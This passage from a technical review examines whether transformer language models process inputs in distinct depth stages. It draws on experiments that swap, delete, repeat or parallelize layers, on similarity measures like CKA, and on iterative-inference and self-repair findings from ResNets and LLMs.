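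The 2025 version tested this by repeating layers. Its main experiment ran each layer in a block of five neighbouring layers twice. In the paper's example, each copy directly follows its original, so repeating layers 5 to 7 would give 4-5-5-6-6-7-7-8. Repeating layers removes nothing from the model, unlike deleting or replacing them. It tests what happens when a layer receives its own output and makes its correction again.

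Repeating a block from the second half of the model consistently lowered the entropy of the final distribution compared with the unaltered model. Repeating an earlier block lowered it less or not at all. Repeating a block that started at around 80 to 90% of the model's depth also improved benchmark scores, which the paper illustrates with Qwen models on HellaSwag. An appendix reports the same entropy experiment with three-layer blocks.

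Suppose a late block changes the probabilities of "Oslo", "Bergen" and "the" from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If a second pass through the block changes the scores by the same amounts, the probabilities become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.80 and then to 0.53 nats. The results are what one would expect if late layers push the scores in a consistent direction and can do so more than once.

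This result is the paper's best evidence that late layers affect the output differently from early ones, because it comes from changing the model and the hypothesis predicts the outcome. It is weaker evidence of how they do so. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raising the score of "Oslo" by 1 has the same effect as lowering every other token's score by 1. Lower entropy could therefore come from suppression neurons, prediction neurons or both. Repeating a late block with its suppression neurons switched off could separate them.

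The experiment also doesn't show where the last stage begins, because entropy falls for blocks throughout the second half, which includes prediction ensembling. Five-layer blocks are coarse as well. One block makes up about a tenth of GPT-2 XL but nearly a third of the 16 layers in Llama 3.2 1B, where it could easily cover all of one stage and part of another.

The benchmark gains suggest that repetition does more than increase the model's confidence. Multiplying all scores by the same factor would lower entropy but leave the top token unchanged at every position. But HellaSwag can't fully rule out simple rescaling, because it is usually scored by adding up log-probabilities over each ending, and rescaling can change which ending scores highest. Top-1 accuracy on ordinary text would settle the question, since rescaling alone can't change it.

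Changing the name from "residual sharpening" to "residual calibration" also changes the evidence needed. A sharper distribution is a more confident one, while a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gets 70% of its answers right should become more confident if its confidence is 60%, but less confident if it is 90%. The fall in entropy supports sharpening, but it doesn't show whether the model's confidence is now closer to its accuracy.

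Joshi and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the later name. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, they found that several open models went through a "confidence correction phase" in their upper layers, after the answer was effectively fixed. They also found that a small change along one direction in the residual stream improved calibration without reducing accuracy. But they conclude that calibration develops throughout the forward pass, which is harder to reconcile with assigning it to one final stage.

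### Blocks of similar layers

Most of these measurements were designed with a particular stage in mind, but centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the layers with each other and requires no prior idea of what they do. It measures how closely the similarities between texts' vectors at one layer match those at another, so two layers can score highly even if they use entirely different coordinates.

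In its simplest form, CKA starts from two tables of numbers, X and Y, one for each layer. Each row holds the vector for one text, and each column is shifted so that its mean is zero. The score is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If every vector had only one coordinate, the score would be the squared correlation between the two layers' values across texts. A score of 1 means the layers arrange the texts the same way, up to rotation and overall scale, and a score near 0 means their arrangements are unrelated.

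Lad and colleagues computed the score from last-token vectors for texts from the Pile, in batches of 128, with a correction for small samples. The grids contain blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations, which is roughly what stages would produce. The contrast between blocks varies greatly between models. The colour scale runs from 0 to 1 for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1.4B, but it starts at 0.60 for GPT-2 Large, so even that model's least similar layers have a good deal in common.

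Neighbouring layers would have high CKA scores in any residual network, since their streams differ by only one layer's output. A block appears where a run of layers changes the stream little, and it ends where a layer changes the stream a lot. CKA is therefore a reasonable way to look for abrupt changes in representation, but a poor guide to whether the layers inside a block do the same work. Ten layers could each add a small correction of a completely different kind and still form a single block.

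### Which boundaries the swaps can locate

The evidence varies in whether it comes from changing the model and in how precisely it identifies a depth.

| Evidence | What the researchers changed | Where it finds a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from swaps and deletions | Position or presence of a layer | First layer; last two layers in Pythia |
| Cosine similarities after swaps | Position of a layer | Near the midpoint, in two models |
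| Repetition | Number of times a layer runs | Between the earlier and later halves |
| Earlier patching and steering | Activations | Early to middle layers, by type of feature |
| Attention to nearby tokens | Nothing | Early layers, with no sharp edge |
| Word-in-context probe | Nothing | Broad peak near the middle |
| Logit lens and neuron types | Nothing | Second half, with changes near 85 to 90% of depth |
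| CKA | Nothing | Edges between blocks, which vary by model |

Swapping layers doesn't show at what depth detokenization ends, which is the first of the three boundaries between the stages. The second boundary, near the midpoint, appears in the cosine similarities of two models, but the damage from swaps has no reported peak there. The evidence for the third, where residual calibration starts at about 90% of the model's depth, comes from the types of neurons.

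The most damaging swaps also count against the hypothesis, because they seem to fall within stages rather than across the boundaries between them. In a 32-layer Pythia model, the last 10% of the stack is about three layers, so layers 31 and 32 both belong to residual calibration, yet swapping them is catastrophic. Swapping layers 1 and 2 is also catastrophic, and both belong to detokenization if that stage lasts for several layers.

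One solution is to make the first and last stages a single layer each. Both catastrophic swaps would then cross a stage boundary, and the 2024 abstract does assign sharpening to "the last layer". But local attention continues beyond the first layer, and suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers, not just the final one. Single-layer stages would fit the swap results but no longer fit much of the other evidence. The alternative is to accept that swap damage reflects something specific to the first and last layers, in which case it offers little support for the stages on either side of them.

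### From "universal" stages to a hypothesis

In June 2024, Lad and colleagues hypothesized "four universal stages of inference" based on eight models. The word "universal" was bolder than the rest of the paper, where they called their evidence tentative. The June 2025 version covers sixteen models and presents the stages as a "framework". In it, they conclude that the stages emerge across architectures and scales, and that transformers carry out inference as an ordered series of specialized kinds of computation.

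The NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, makes a more cautious claim in its abstract. It calls the four stages a hypothesis, motivated by the uneven effects of deleting and swapping layers and observed across several model families, and it drops the words "universal" and "framework". This wording fits the evidence better, because no single measurement identifies all four stages and several of the measurements overlap.

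Lad and colleagues already warned in the 2024 version that the stages are fuzzy and overlap. In the 2025 version, they add that they have not isolated what causes the differences between models. In both versions, they also say that the stages describe aggregate patterns and that individual tokens may follow their own paths, for example in the recall of facts.

Averaging over tokens can hide a sharp change. If each token's prediction formed in a single step, but at different layers between 10 and 20 for different tokens, the average KL divergence would decline smoothly over those ten layers. Averaging can also create a sequence that no token follows. If half the tokens needed only layers 5 to 10 and the other half needed only layers 15 to 20, the average would show two successive stages, even though each token went through only one.

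## The case for a shared middle between two distinct ends

*Transformer Layers as Painters*, which Sun and colleagues released in July 2024 and published at the AAAI conference in 2025, divides the stack into a beginning of a few layers, a long middle, and an ending of one or two layers. This division has two boundaries, whereas four stages would need three. The middle layers share a format for the residual stream but do different work on it.

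The title compares a transformer's layers to painters on an assembly line. Each painter receives a canvas, adds a few strokes or none, and passes it on. The painters have different specialties, such as birds or wheels, but they all understand paintings in the same way. This lets a painter work on a canvas that arrives early or out of turn, although the background may cover part of the foreground. Sun and colleagues offer the analogy as an aid to thinking about layers, not as a theory.

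Sun and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. BERT is an encoder, so its attention runs in both directions and it doesn't generate text one token at a time. Lad and colleagues mainly compared output distributions, while Sun and colleagues mostly measured benchmark scores. For Llama 2 they used HellaSwag, LAMBADA, the ARC science questions, WinoGrande (which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to) and GSM8K (math word problems). They rescaled each score so that guessing gives 0 and the unaltered model gives 1, then took the median.

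A median can hide a collapse on some tasks. Five scores of 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 have a median of 0.8, even though the model has lost nearly all its performance on two benchmarks. The BERT results have a different weakness, because the usual evaluation fine-tunes the model on each task, which lets the weights adapt to the new arrangement. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the BERT experiments with the model frozen and only a small output head trained. The Llama 2 weights stayed frozen in all the main experiments.

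### Where the three zones come from

Sun and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 2 7B and switched neighbouring ones, and measured the effect on LAMBADA. The model was fairly robust to both interventions except in the first and last few layers, and skipping an early layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues found much the same pattern in their swaps.

Sun and colleagues then used cosine similarity to compare the residual stream after each layer with the stream after each of the others. The streams after the middle layers were all similar, even when the layers were far apart. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 40 layers, they describe four or five groups: the first layer alone, the next three layers, the long middle, and the last one or two layers. They reduce these to three zones. The beginning has three layers in the 13B model and two in the 7B model, so counting one layer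 differently would change the comparison.

As with CKA, high similarity is weak evidence of a shared space, because a residual network produces it almost automatically, even between distant layers. Suppose each layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream and orthogonal to it. After 25 such layers, the stream still has a cosine similarity of about 0.88 with its starting point, even though each added vector is unrelated to the earlier ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying only that high similarity may indicate a shared space and that low similarity is better evidence that two spaces differ. They put more weight on the finding that the similar layers are also the ones that tolerate skipping and switching.

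A further check used 100 LAMBADA samples to test Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The three zones were already clear in the 70-million-parameter model, and the ending was a single layer at every size. That fits the catastrophic effect of swapping Pythia's last two layers, since the swap moves the only ending layer out of place. Sun and colleagues are less consistent about the beginning. They report that its share of the stack shrinks as models grow, but also conclude that its number of layers grows in proportion to the total, which would keep its share constant.

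### Rearranging the whole middle

Swapping two adjacent layers barely changes the layer order of a 32-layer model. For a stronger test of the shared middle, Sun and colleagues intervened on a block of layers centred on the midpoint and gradually widened it to include nearly every layer. The table lists their interventions from most to least damaging, with a seven-layer model whose middle is layers 3 to 5 as the example.

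| Intervention | Order | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Middle repeat | 1-2-4-4-4-6-7 | Whether the central layer can do the work of the others |
| Skip | 1-2-6-7 | Whether the model can work without the middle layers |
| Parallel | 1-2-(3, 4, 5 together)-6-7 | Whether the middle layers need each other's output |
| Reverse | 1-2-5-4-3-6-7 | Whether the middle layers work in the opposite order |
| Random order | for example, 1-2-4-5-3-6-7 | Whether they work in an arbitrary order |
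| Looped parallel | 1-2-(3, 4, 5 together, three times)-6-7 | Whether parallel layers do better once they receive each other's output |

Sun and colleagues present the scores as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. Middle repeat is the worst by a wide margin, and its scores soon fall to the level of random guessing. With the other interventions, performance falls gradually as the block widens, which they call graceful degradation.

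Scores for the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 follow a similar trend as the percentage of skipped layers increases. This suggests that the tolerance for skipping belongs to the middle as a whole rather than to a fixed number of spare layers. The tolerance has a limit, though. Fine-tuning the 7B model on ARC for one epoch improved its scores when fewer than 30% of the layers were missing, but lowered them beyond that point.

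Reversing or shuffling the middle layers does less damage than skipping them, so the moved layers still contribute something useful. This comparison is the main support for a common format. If a middle layer couldn't use a stream from the wrong depth, its correction would be noise, and the model would probably do better without it. As with adjacent swaps, some of the benefit may come from the layers' average output.

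Shuffling the layers does less damage than reversing them, averaged over ten random orders. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, while any other arrangement keeps at least some pairs in the right order. The distance each layer moves could also explain the difference. Reversing 15 layers moves each by 7.5 places on average, while shuffling them moves each by about 5.

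Neither explanation gives a general rule. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. Over 60 datasets, accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.682 when the layers ran in reverse and to 0.650 when they ran in shuffled order. Those experiments rearranged all the layers, while Sun and colleagues left the two ends in place, so a sensitive first or last layer could explain some of the difference.

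The results for language models vary too. Mistral 7B behaves much like Llama 2, which has a similar architecture. Pythia 6.9B is less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Lad and colleagues found that Pythia's middle layers tolerate being moved by one place, so its layers may share a format only over shorter distances.

### Running the middle layers in parallel

In the parallel experiment, every layer in the block receives the same input, x, and the model passes on the average of their outputs. For M layers, the stream after the block is:

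x + (1/M)(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x))

When the layers in a block run in parallel, none of them can use what another has added. The model still performs better than when the block is skipped, though worse than when the block runs in reverse. Running about half of Llama 2 7B's layers in parallel should also roughly halve the model's running time, provided the hardware has enough memory to run them all at once.

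However, averaging also divides each layer's correction by M, so in a block of ten layers, each contributes a tenth of what it would add to the same x if it ran alone. The damage could come from the missing exchange between layers, the smaller corrections, or both.

Sun and colleagues also looped the parallel block, feeding its averaged output back in so that each layer ran again on a stream containing some of every other layer's work. Three passes did much better than one. Of all the interventions, looping had the least effect on both Llama 2 and BERT, except when the block contained only one layer. In that case, a single pass is the normal model, and looping runs the layer three times.

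Sun and colleagues use an analogy to painters to explain why looping helps. Someone who paints wheels may add nothing until there is a car on the canvas, so a second pass gives her something to work with. But looping also restores the size of the corrections. If each pass adds one Mth of the total, it takes M passes to add all of it. This would explain why they also found that the best number of passes grows roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when nearly the whole model runs in parallel.

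Adding up the corrections in one pass, instead of averaging them, would help distinguish the two explanations. The corrections would have their normal size, but the layers would still have no access to each other's output. If that worked as well as looping, the layers would not have needed that access.

### Why copies do more damage than gaps

Sun and colleagues infer that the middle layers do different work because reordering them, which keeps every layer, degrades the model gradually, while replacing them with copies of the central layer ruins the output. The copies keep the number of steps the same, so they would have done no harm if the middle layers were interchangeable.

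A toy model shows why replacing layers with copies of another layer can do even more damage than skipping them. Suppose a model has five middle layers, and each adds 1 to a different coordinate of the stream, whatever its input. The full correction is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the distance between this and the altered model's correction can represent the damage.

| Intervention | Total correction | Distance from the full correction |
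|---|---|---|
| Middle repeat | (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) | 4.5 |
| Skip | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.2 |
| Parallel | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| Looped parallel, three passes | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| Reverse or random order | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The toy model reproduces the bottom of the real ranking but not the top, where looped parallel execution beats random order in Llama 2. It also predicts the same result for reversing layers as for shuffling them. Its assumption of fixed corrections is too simple, because real layers respond to what earlier layers have added.

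Middle repeat and skip both lose the work of the four layers around the central one, but middle repeat keeps the central layer's work. Its extra damage must therefore come from adding the same correction too many times. Sun and colleagues found signs of this when they intervened on five layers of Llama 2 7B. After skipping, the pattern of similarities between streams at different depths stayed much the same as in the full model. After repetition, the streams drifted apart, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the copies push the stream out of the shared space, like someone painting wheels over and over on the same canvas.

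This explanation makes the collapse weaker evidence about what the layers do. The collapse still rules out identical layers, but its severity mostly reflects how far the stream overshoots rather than how different the layers are. A central layer that did the same work as its neighbours, but with a correction twice as long, would also overshoot. Replacing one layer at a time, as Garcia does, limits the problem because only one correction runs twice.

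When Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times, performance stayed below that of the full model. Lad and colleagues found gains from repetition, but only for late blocks. Whether repeating a layer helps may therefore depend on its depth as well as on the model.

### Whether reasoning depends on layer order

Scores on GSM8K and ARC decline most steeply under most of the interventions, while scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande hold up better. Sun and colleagues call the second pair "semantic" tasks. They suggest that a model can choose a sensible ending to a story from meaning alone, but that reasoning also has a structure that depends on the layers running in order.

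A simpler explanation is that long, difficult answers fail sooner under any kind of damage. To solve a GSM8K problem, the model writes out several calculations, and one wrong number usually makes the final answer wrong. Suppose a solution has eight steps, and an intervention lowers the chance of getting each one right from 95% to 80%. The chance of getting all eight right then falls from 66% to 17%.

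The skip experiment favours the simpler explanation, because scores on GSM8K and ARC also fall fastest when layers are skipped, even though the remaining layers still run in their trained order. Skipping leaves fewer layers to run in sequence, so the result is compatible with the broader claim that reasoning needs many successive steps. It can't support the narrower claim that the order of those steps matters more for reasoning than for other tasks.

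Answer length does not explain ARC as well, because ARC is a multiple-choice benchmark, like HellaSwag, and errors cannot build up over a written solution. But its questions may leave the correct option with a smaller lead. On a logarithmic scale, a disturbance of 0.3 can overturn a lead of 0.2 but not a lead of 2. Sun and colleagues classify ARC here as abstract reasoning, which is doubtful because some science exam questions mainly require recalling a fact.

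The best evidence for their interpretation comes from running the middle layers in parallel. GSM8K was the only benchmark on which performance didn't degrade gracefully. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about the total cost of three sets of clothes. The full model multiplied $16.50, $22.50 and $42 by 3 and got the correct total, $243. With apparently only three layers in parallel, the altered model set up the same three multiplications but got all of them wrong. It also added the results incorrectly, giving $192.50 when they sum to $263.

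The model still produced the plan but got the arithmetic wrong, as one would expect if multiplication needs several layers to work in sequence within a single pass. But the plan mostly copied prices from the question and could be phrased in many acceptable ways, while each product has only one correct value, so a generally weakened model might fail in the same way. Averaging also reduced each of the three layers' corrections to a third of its size, so even here the loss of sequence isn't the only change.

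A fairer test would compare the tasks at equal damage, by choosing a skip and a reversal that lower HellaSwag by the same amount and then measuring GSM8K under both. If GSM8K fell further under reversal, it would depend on order in a way that HellaSwag doesn't. If it fell equally far, general difficulty could explain the result. Sun and colleagues describe their conclusion as empirical, but they observed only the steeper decline, and its link to order remains an interpretation. Later work measures more directly how the use of depth varies from token to token.

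### No boundary inside the middle

In both the three-zone and four-stage views, the layers at the ends differ from those in the middle, and a middle layer can do specialized work. The separate first layer in the 13B model also fits Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as an extension of the embedding. The views differ about the midpoint of the stack, where Lad and colleagues place the change from feature engineering to prediction ensembling and Sun and colleagues find no boundary.

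A shared format doesn't rule out separate stages, because layers in two successive stages could use the same format for different purposes. Reversing the order of the middle layers is a more direct test. In a 32-layer model, reversing the middle 15 makes most of the proposed prediction layers run before most of the feature layers in that block. If the prediction layers needed the finished features, the output should collapse. In Llama 2 7B it degrades gradually, which is evidence against a strict handover from one stage to the next. It is weaker evidence against overlapping stages, which Lad and colleagues describe, because the undisturbed early layers may already have produced enough features for a rough prediction.

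These experiments are also poorly suited to finding a boundary at the midpoint. Every reversed block is centred there, so every reversal wide enough to change the order noticeably crosses the proposed boundary, and there are no reversals elsewhere for comparison. Reversing layers 7 to 12, 14 to 19 and 21 to 26 in separate runs would provide that comparison, because only the second block crosses the midpoint. Existing experiments that skip a single layer or swap neighbouring layers do cover the whole stack, and Sun and colleagues report no peak in damage near the centre.

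The two groups' similarity measurements also seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues see one uniform middle, while Lad and colleagues see several blocks. Part of the reason may be that CKA subtracts the average vector before comparing layers, while ordinary cosine similarity doesn't. A large component of the stream that is the same for every text would make the middle layers look alike under cosine similarity but would not affect CKA. The groups also studied mostly different models, so applying both measures to Llama 2 7B would show whether its middle is uniform or only looks that way.

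## The case for gradual refinement without stages

In iterative inference, each layer improves the model's running prediction. If these improvements are small and overlap, a model can lose one of them, or apply two in the wrong order, without much harm. This account doesn't require a boundary at the midpoint or anywhere else in the model. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers were deleting and shuffling layers in 2016, eight years before Lad and colleagues published their layer-swapping experiments.

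### Deleting and shuffling layers in image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One was a 15-layer VGG, which has no residual connections. The other was a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual blocks, each of which makes the same kind of update as a transformer layer, x + f(x). Deleting any layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference.

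They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which could move a block many places at once. The error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

To explain this, Veit and colleagues wrote out the whole computation of a residual network. With three blocks, the output is:

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)))

At each block, the signal can go through f or skip it. Three blocks therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. The table shows what happens to the eight paths when one block is deleted and when two are swapped.

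| Blocks on the path | After deleting block 2 | After swapping blocks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| 1 | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | Lost | Kept |
| 3 | Kept | Kept |
| 1, 2 | Lost | Kept |
| 1, 3 | Kept | Kept |
| 2, 3 | Lost | Becomes 3, 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Lost | Becomes 1, 3, 2 |

Deleting one layer removes half of the paths through the network, while swapping two adjacent layers changes only a quarter of them. This fits the finding that swapping middle layers of a language model does less harm than deleting them. But the count is a rough guide, because the paths add up exactly to the output only if every block is linear, and real blocks are not.

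Veit and colleagues compare the paths to an ensemble, in which no single member matters much. Their evidence is that the error grows smoothly as more blocks disappear. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, it was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the full network, even though only one path in 1,024 remained. (The paper gives this fraction as roughly one in a million, apparently by mistake.)

The length of the paths seems to matter more than their number. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. A path through 11 of the 54 blocks has a 20% chance of including any given block, and a path through 27 has a 50% chance. Deleting a block therefore leaves most of the short paths that mattered in training intact. To test this, Veit and colleagues trained a new network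 using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, which kept the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), by Abdi and Nahavandi, extends the argument with a 14-layer network that has ten residual functions side by side in each block. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the 110-layer ResNet with about the same number of parameters. Long chains of blocks therefore aren't necessary for this task. The result doesn't show how a deep network solves the task, since a network trained with parallel functions may learn a different method. Sorting small images into ten classes may also need fewer successive steps than processing language does. When Sun and colleagues ran Llama 2's middle layers in parallel, performance fell most on arithmetic.

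### One estimate, improved step by step

The ensemble argument shows that many paths survive a deletion, but not why the remaining blocks can work with input that they never received in training. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, raise this problem and propose that the blocks in a group all estimate the same features. If A is the value that a feature is converging towards, and aₖ is the estimate after block k, then the average error over many inputs should be zero at every block:

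E[aₖ − A] = 0

Later blocks make the estimate more precise, but it remains an estimate of the same thing. Deleting a block therefore gives the next one a rougher version of its usual input. For example, Greff and colleagues show the nine image patches that most strongly activated one filter in a 50-layer ResNet. After the first block, three patches showed light sources and six showed bright reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections, so the filter had become more selective while still responding to bright spots.

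Greff and colleagues also measured the errors on 5,000 images. The average error was close to zero in three of the network's four groups of blocks, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The shrinking is less informative than it looks, because A is unknown and the natural substitute for it is the group's last output. Even a random walk gets closer to its endpoint, on average, as fewer steps remain.

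Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, avoid this problem by using the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. For a small update, the loss changes by approximately the dot product of the update and the gradient:

L(x + f(x)) ≈ L(x) + f(x) · ∇L(x)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a block lowers the loss if its output points at least slightly the opposite way. In several ResNets, the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was consistently negative, especially in later blocks.

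If the last block makes a general improvement, running it again should help. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a 110-layer ResNet 20 more times, scaling its output so that the activations did not explode. Accuracy on borderline test images, where a small change in probability would flip the answer, rose from 43% to 53%. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five images.

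The same experiments also showed that not every block refines. In networks that kept one resolution throughout, or changed it only by averaging neighbouring pixels, the first few blocks changed the representation substantially. The vector that a block added could be twice as long as its input. Later blocks made small adjustments. Jastrzębski and colleagues, who gave iterative inference its mathematical form, call the early behaviour representation learning and reserve the term iterative refinement for the later behaviour.

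### The running prediction in a language model

Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, but the alignment was still far stronger than chance. Each vector covered all 2,048 positions in a text, so it had about 8.4 million coordinates, and only 5% of random pairs of vectors with that many coordinates had a cosine below −0.0006.

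With the tuned lens, they also saw that the prediction tended to converge smoothly on the final output, with perplexity falling at each successive layer. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, though modestly less well, which suggests that neighbouring layers encode their predictions in similar ways. In Pythia 12B, one early layer introduced two coordinates with extremely high variance. Apart from those two, the representation drifted gradually with depth, as one would expect without stages.

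However, a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The remaining 99.75% could be preparing features for later layers or later tokens. A negative cosine is also weak evidence about what kind of work a layer does, because any useful layer should lower the loss, whether it joins word fragments or suppresses unlikely tokens. The test shows that Pythia's layers help, but they would also help if the four-stage or three-zone view were correct.

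### Deletion damage at known boundaries

Unlike language models, many ResNets have built-in stages. At certain blocks, the network reduces the resolution of the image and usually increases the number of features it records at each point. The 110-layer ResNet does this twice, which divides its 54 blocks into three groups of 18. Greff and colleagues argue that the level of description changes at these blocks, for example from simple shapes to more abstract features, and that the blocks in between refine the description.

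If deletion can detect a boundary between stages, the damage should peak where the resolution changes. Veit and colleagues found such peaks, which were modest on CIFAR-10 and tended to be larger on ImageNet, a harder set of images.

Vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens through layers of the same shape, are a useful intermediate case. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found that they could remove any single layer except the first without substantially reducing accuracy. Removing layers did more harm to models trained on larger datasets, perhaps because those models used their layers more fully.

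| Network | Built-in change inside the stack | Where deleting one block or layer does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet (Veit and colleagues) | Two changes of resolution | Blocks that change the resolution |
| 10-block ResNet (Jastrzębski and colleagues) | None | First few blocks, especially the first |
| Vision transformers (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | None | First layer |
| Pythia 6.9B (Belrose and colleagues) | None | First layer |

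The language-model profile is smooth in its interior, which suggests that these models have no internal boundary as abrupt as a change of resolution. This is probably the best evidence for refinement without stages, because deleting layers has revealed boundaries that researchers already knew about.

Tests that delete or swap layers could still miss less abrupt boundaries between stages. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared representations at different depths in vision transformers and found that the layers formed groups resembling the stages of a ResNet, including one very large group near the end. Deleting single layers did not reveal these groups. Training can also hide a real boundary. When Veit and colleagues trained a ResNet with stochastic depth, which randomly drops blocks during training, it became less dependent on the blocks that change the resolution, although the resolution still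 changed in the same places. Dropout may have had a similar effect in GPT-2.

The comparison also applies only to deletion. Veit and colleagues swapped blocks of matching shape and left out those that change the resolution, so no swap crossed a known boundary. To test whether swaps can detect a boundary, researchers would need a network with known stages and uniform layers. They could, for example, train the lower half of a transformer to label parts of speech, freeze it, and then train the upper half to predict the next token from the lower half's output. If swaps across the join did no more damage than swaps elsewhere, the absence of a peak in ordinary language models would be weak evidence against stages.

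### How self-repair hides a layer's contribution

A layer can also look dispensable because later layers compensate when it is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer with its output on a different prompt, which is called resample ablation.

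A sublayer's direct effect is how much its output raises the score of the model's top token, with everything after it held fixed. Its total effect is how far the score falls when the sublayer's output is changed and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose information they might have used.

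Removing an attention sublayer often caused a later one to increase its own contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a sublayer normally adds 2 points to the score, removing it would then lower the score by only 0.6 points, and a deletion test would understate its contribution by a factor of about three. The model had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair.

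Iterative inference could explain why removing or swapping layers often has little effect. Suppose the correct output is 16, and each of four identical layers closes half of the remaining gap. Starting from 0, the layers add 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the output is 15. Without the second layer, the other three add 8, 4 and 2, and the output is 14. The second layer contributed 4, but removing it lowers the output by only 1, because the later layers have a larger gap to close. Swapping any two layers doesn't change the output, because the layers are identical.

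In this toy model, every later layer does more after a deletion, but in the examples from Chinchilla, one later attention sublayer took over while the others hardly changed. That looks more like a specific backup than general refinement, although the late MLPs' response was spread over many layers.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score even rose after they removed a head that had been increasing it. They present iterative inference as a speculative explanation for self-repair.

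They also found that perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from the final normalization. Before the model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If no later layer responds, the change in the correct token's score is:

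Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect

Here Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which is less than half the expected loss.

Setting an output to zero, as a layer deletion does, seems especially likely to cause this. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Zeroing its output reduced S on all of these tokens, while resample ablation reduced it on 91%. Rescaling may therefore explain some of the tolerance that Belrose and Lad found when they deleted whole layers. A swap should be less affected, because both layers still add their output.

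### Specialized components and layers that undo each other

The main difficulty for gradual refinement is that many components have specialized functions. Prediction and suppression neurons act on particular sets of tokens, and the subjoiner head in Pythia 2.8B links fragments of words. Rushing and Nanda found that individual heads had large direct effects on only a small share of tokens. If every component made the same general improvement, each should improve the prediction slightly on almost every token. Copying Llama 2's central layer over its neighbours should also have done little harm, but it ruined the output.

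The improvements may not simply accumulate, either. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to add partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If two such vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

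The opposition is absent in untrained models and develops during pretraining. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction, which shows that the opposition is a response to the previous layer. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. The prediction can still improve steadily, but part of what each layer writes lasts only one step.

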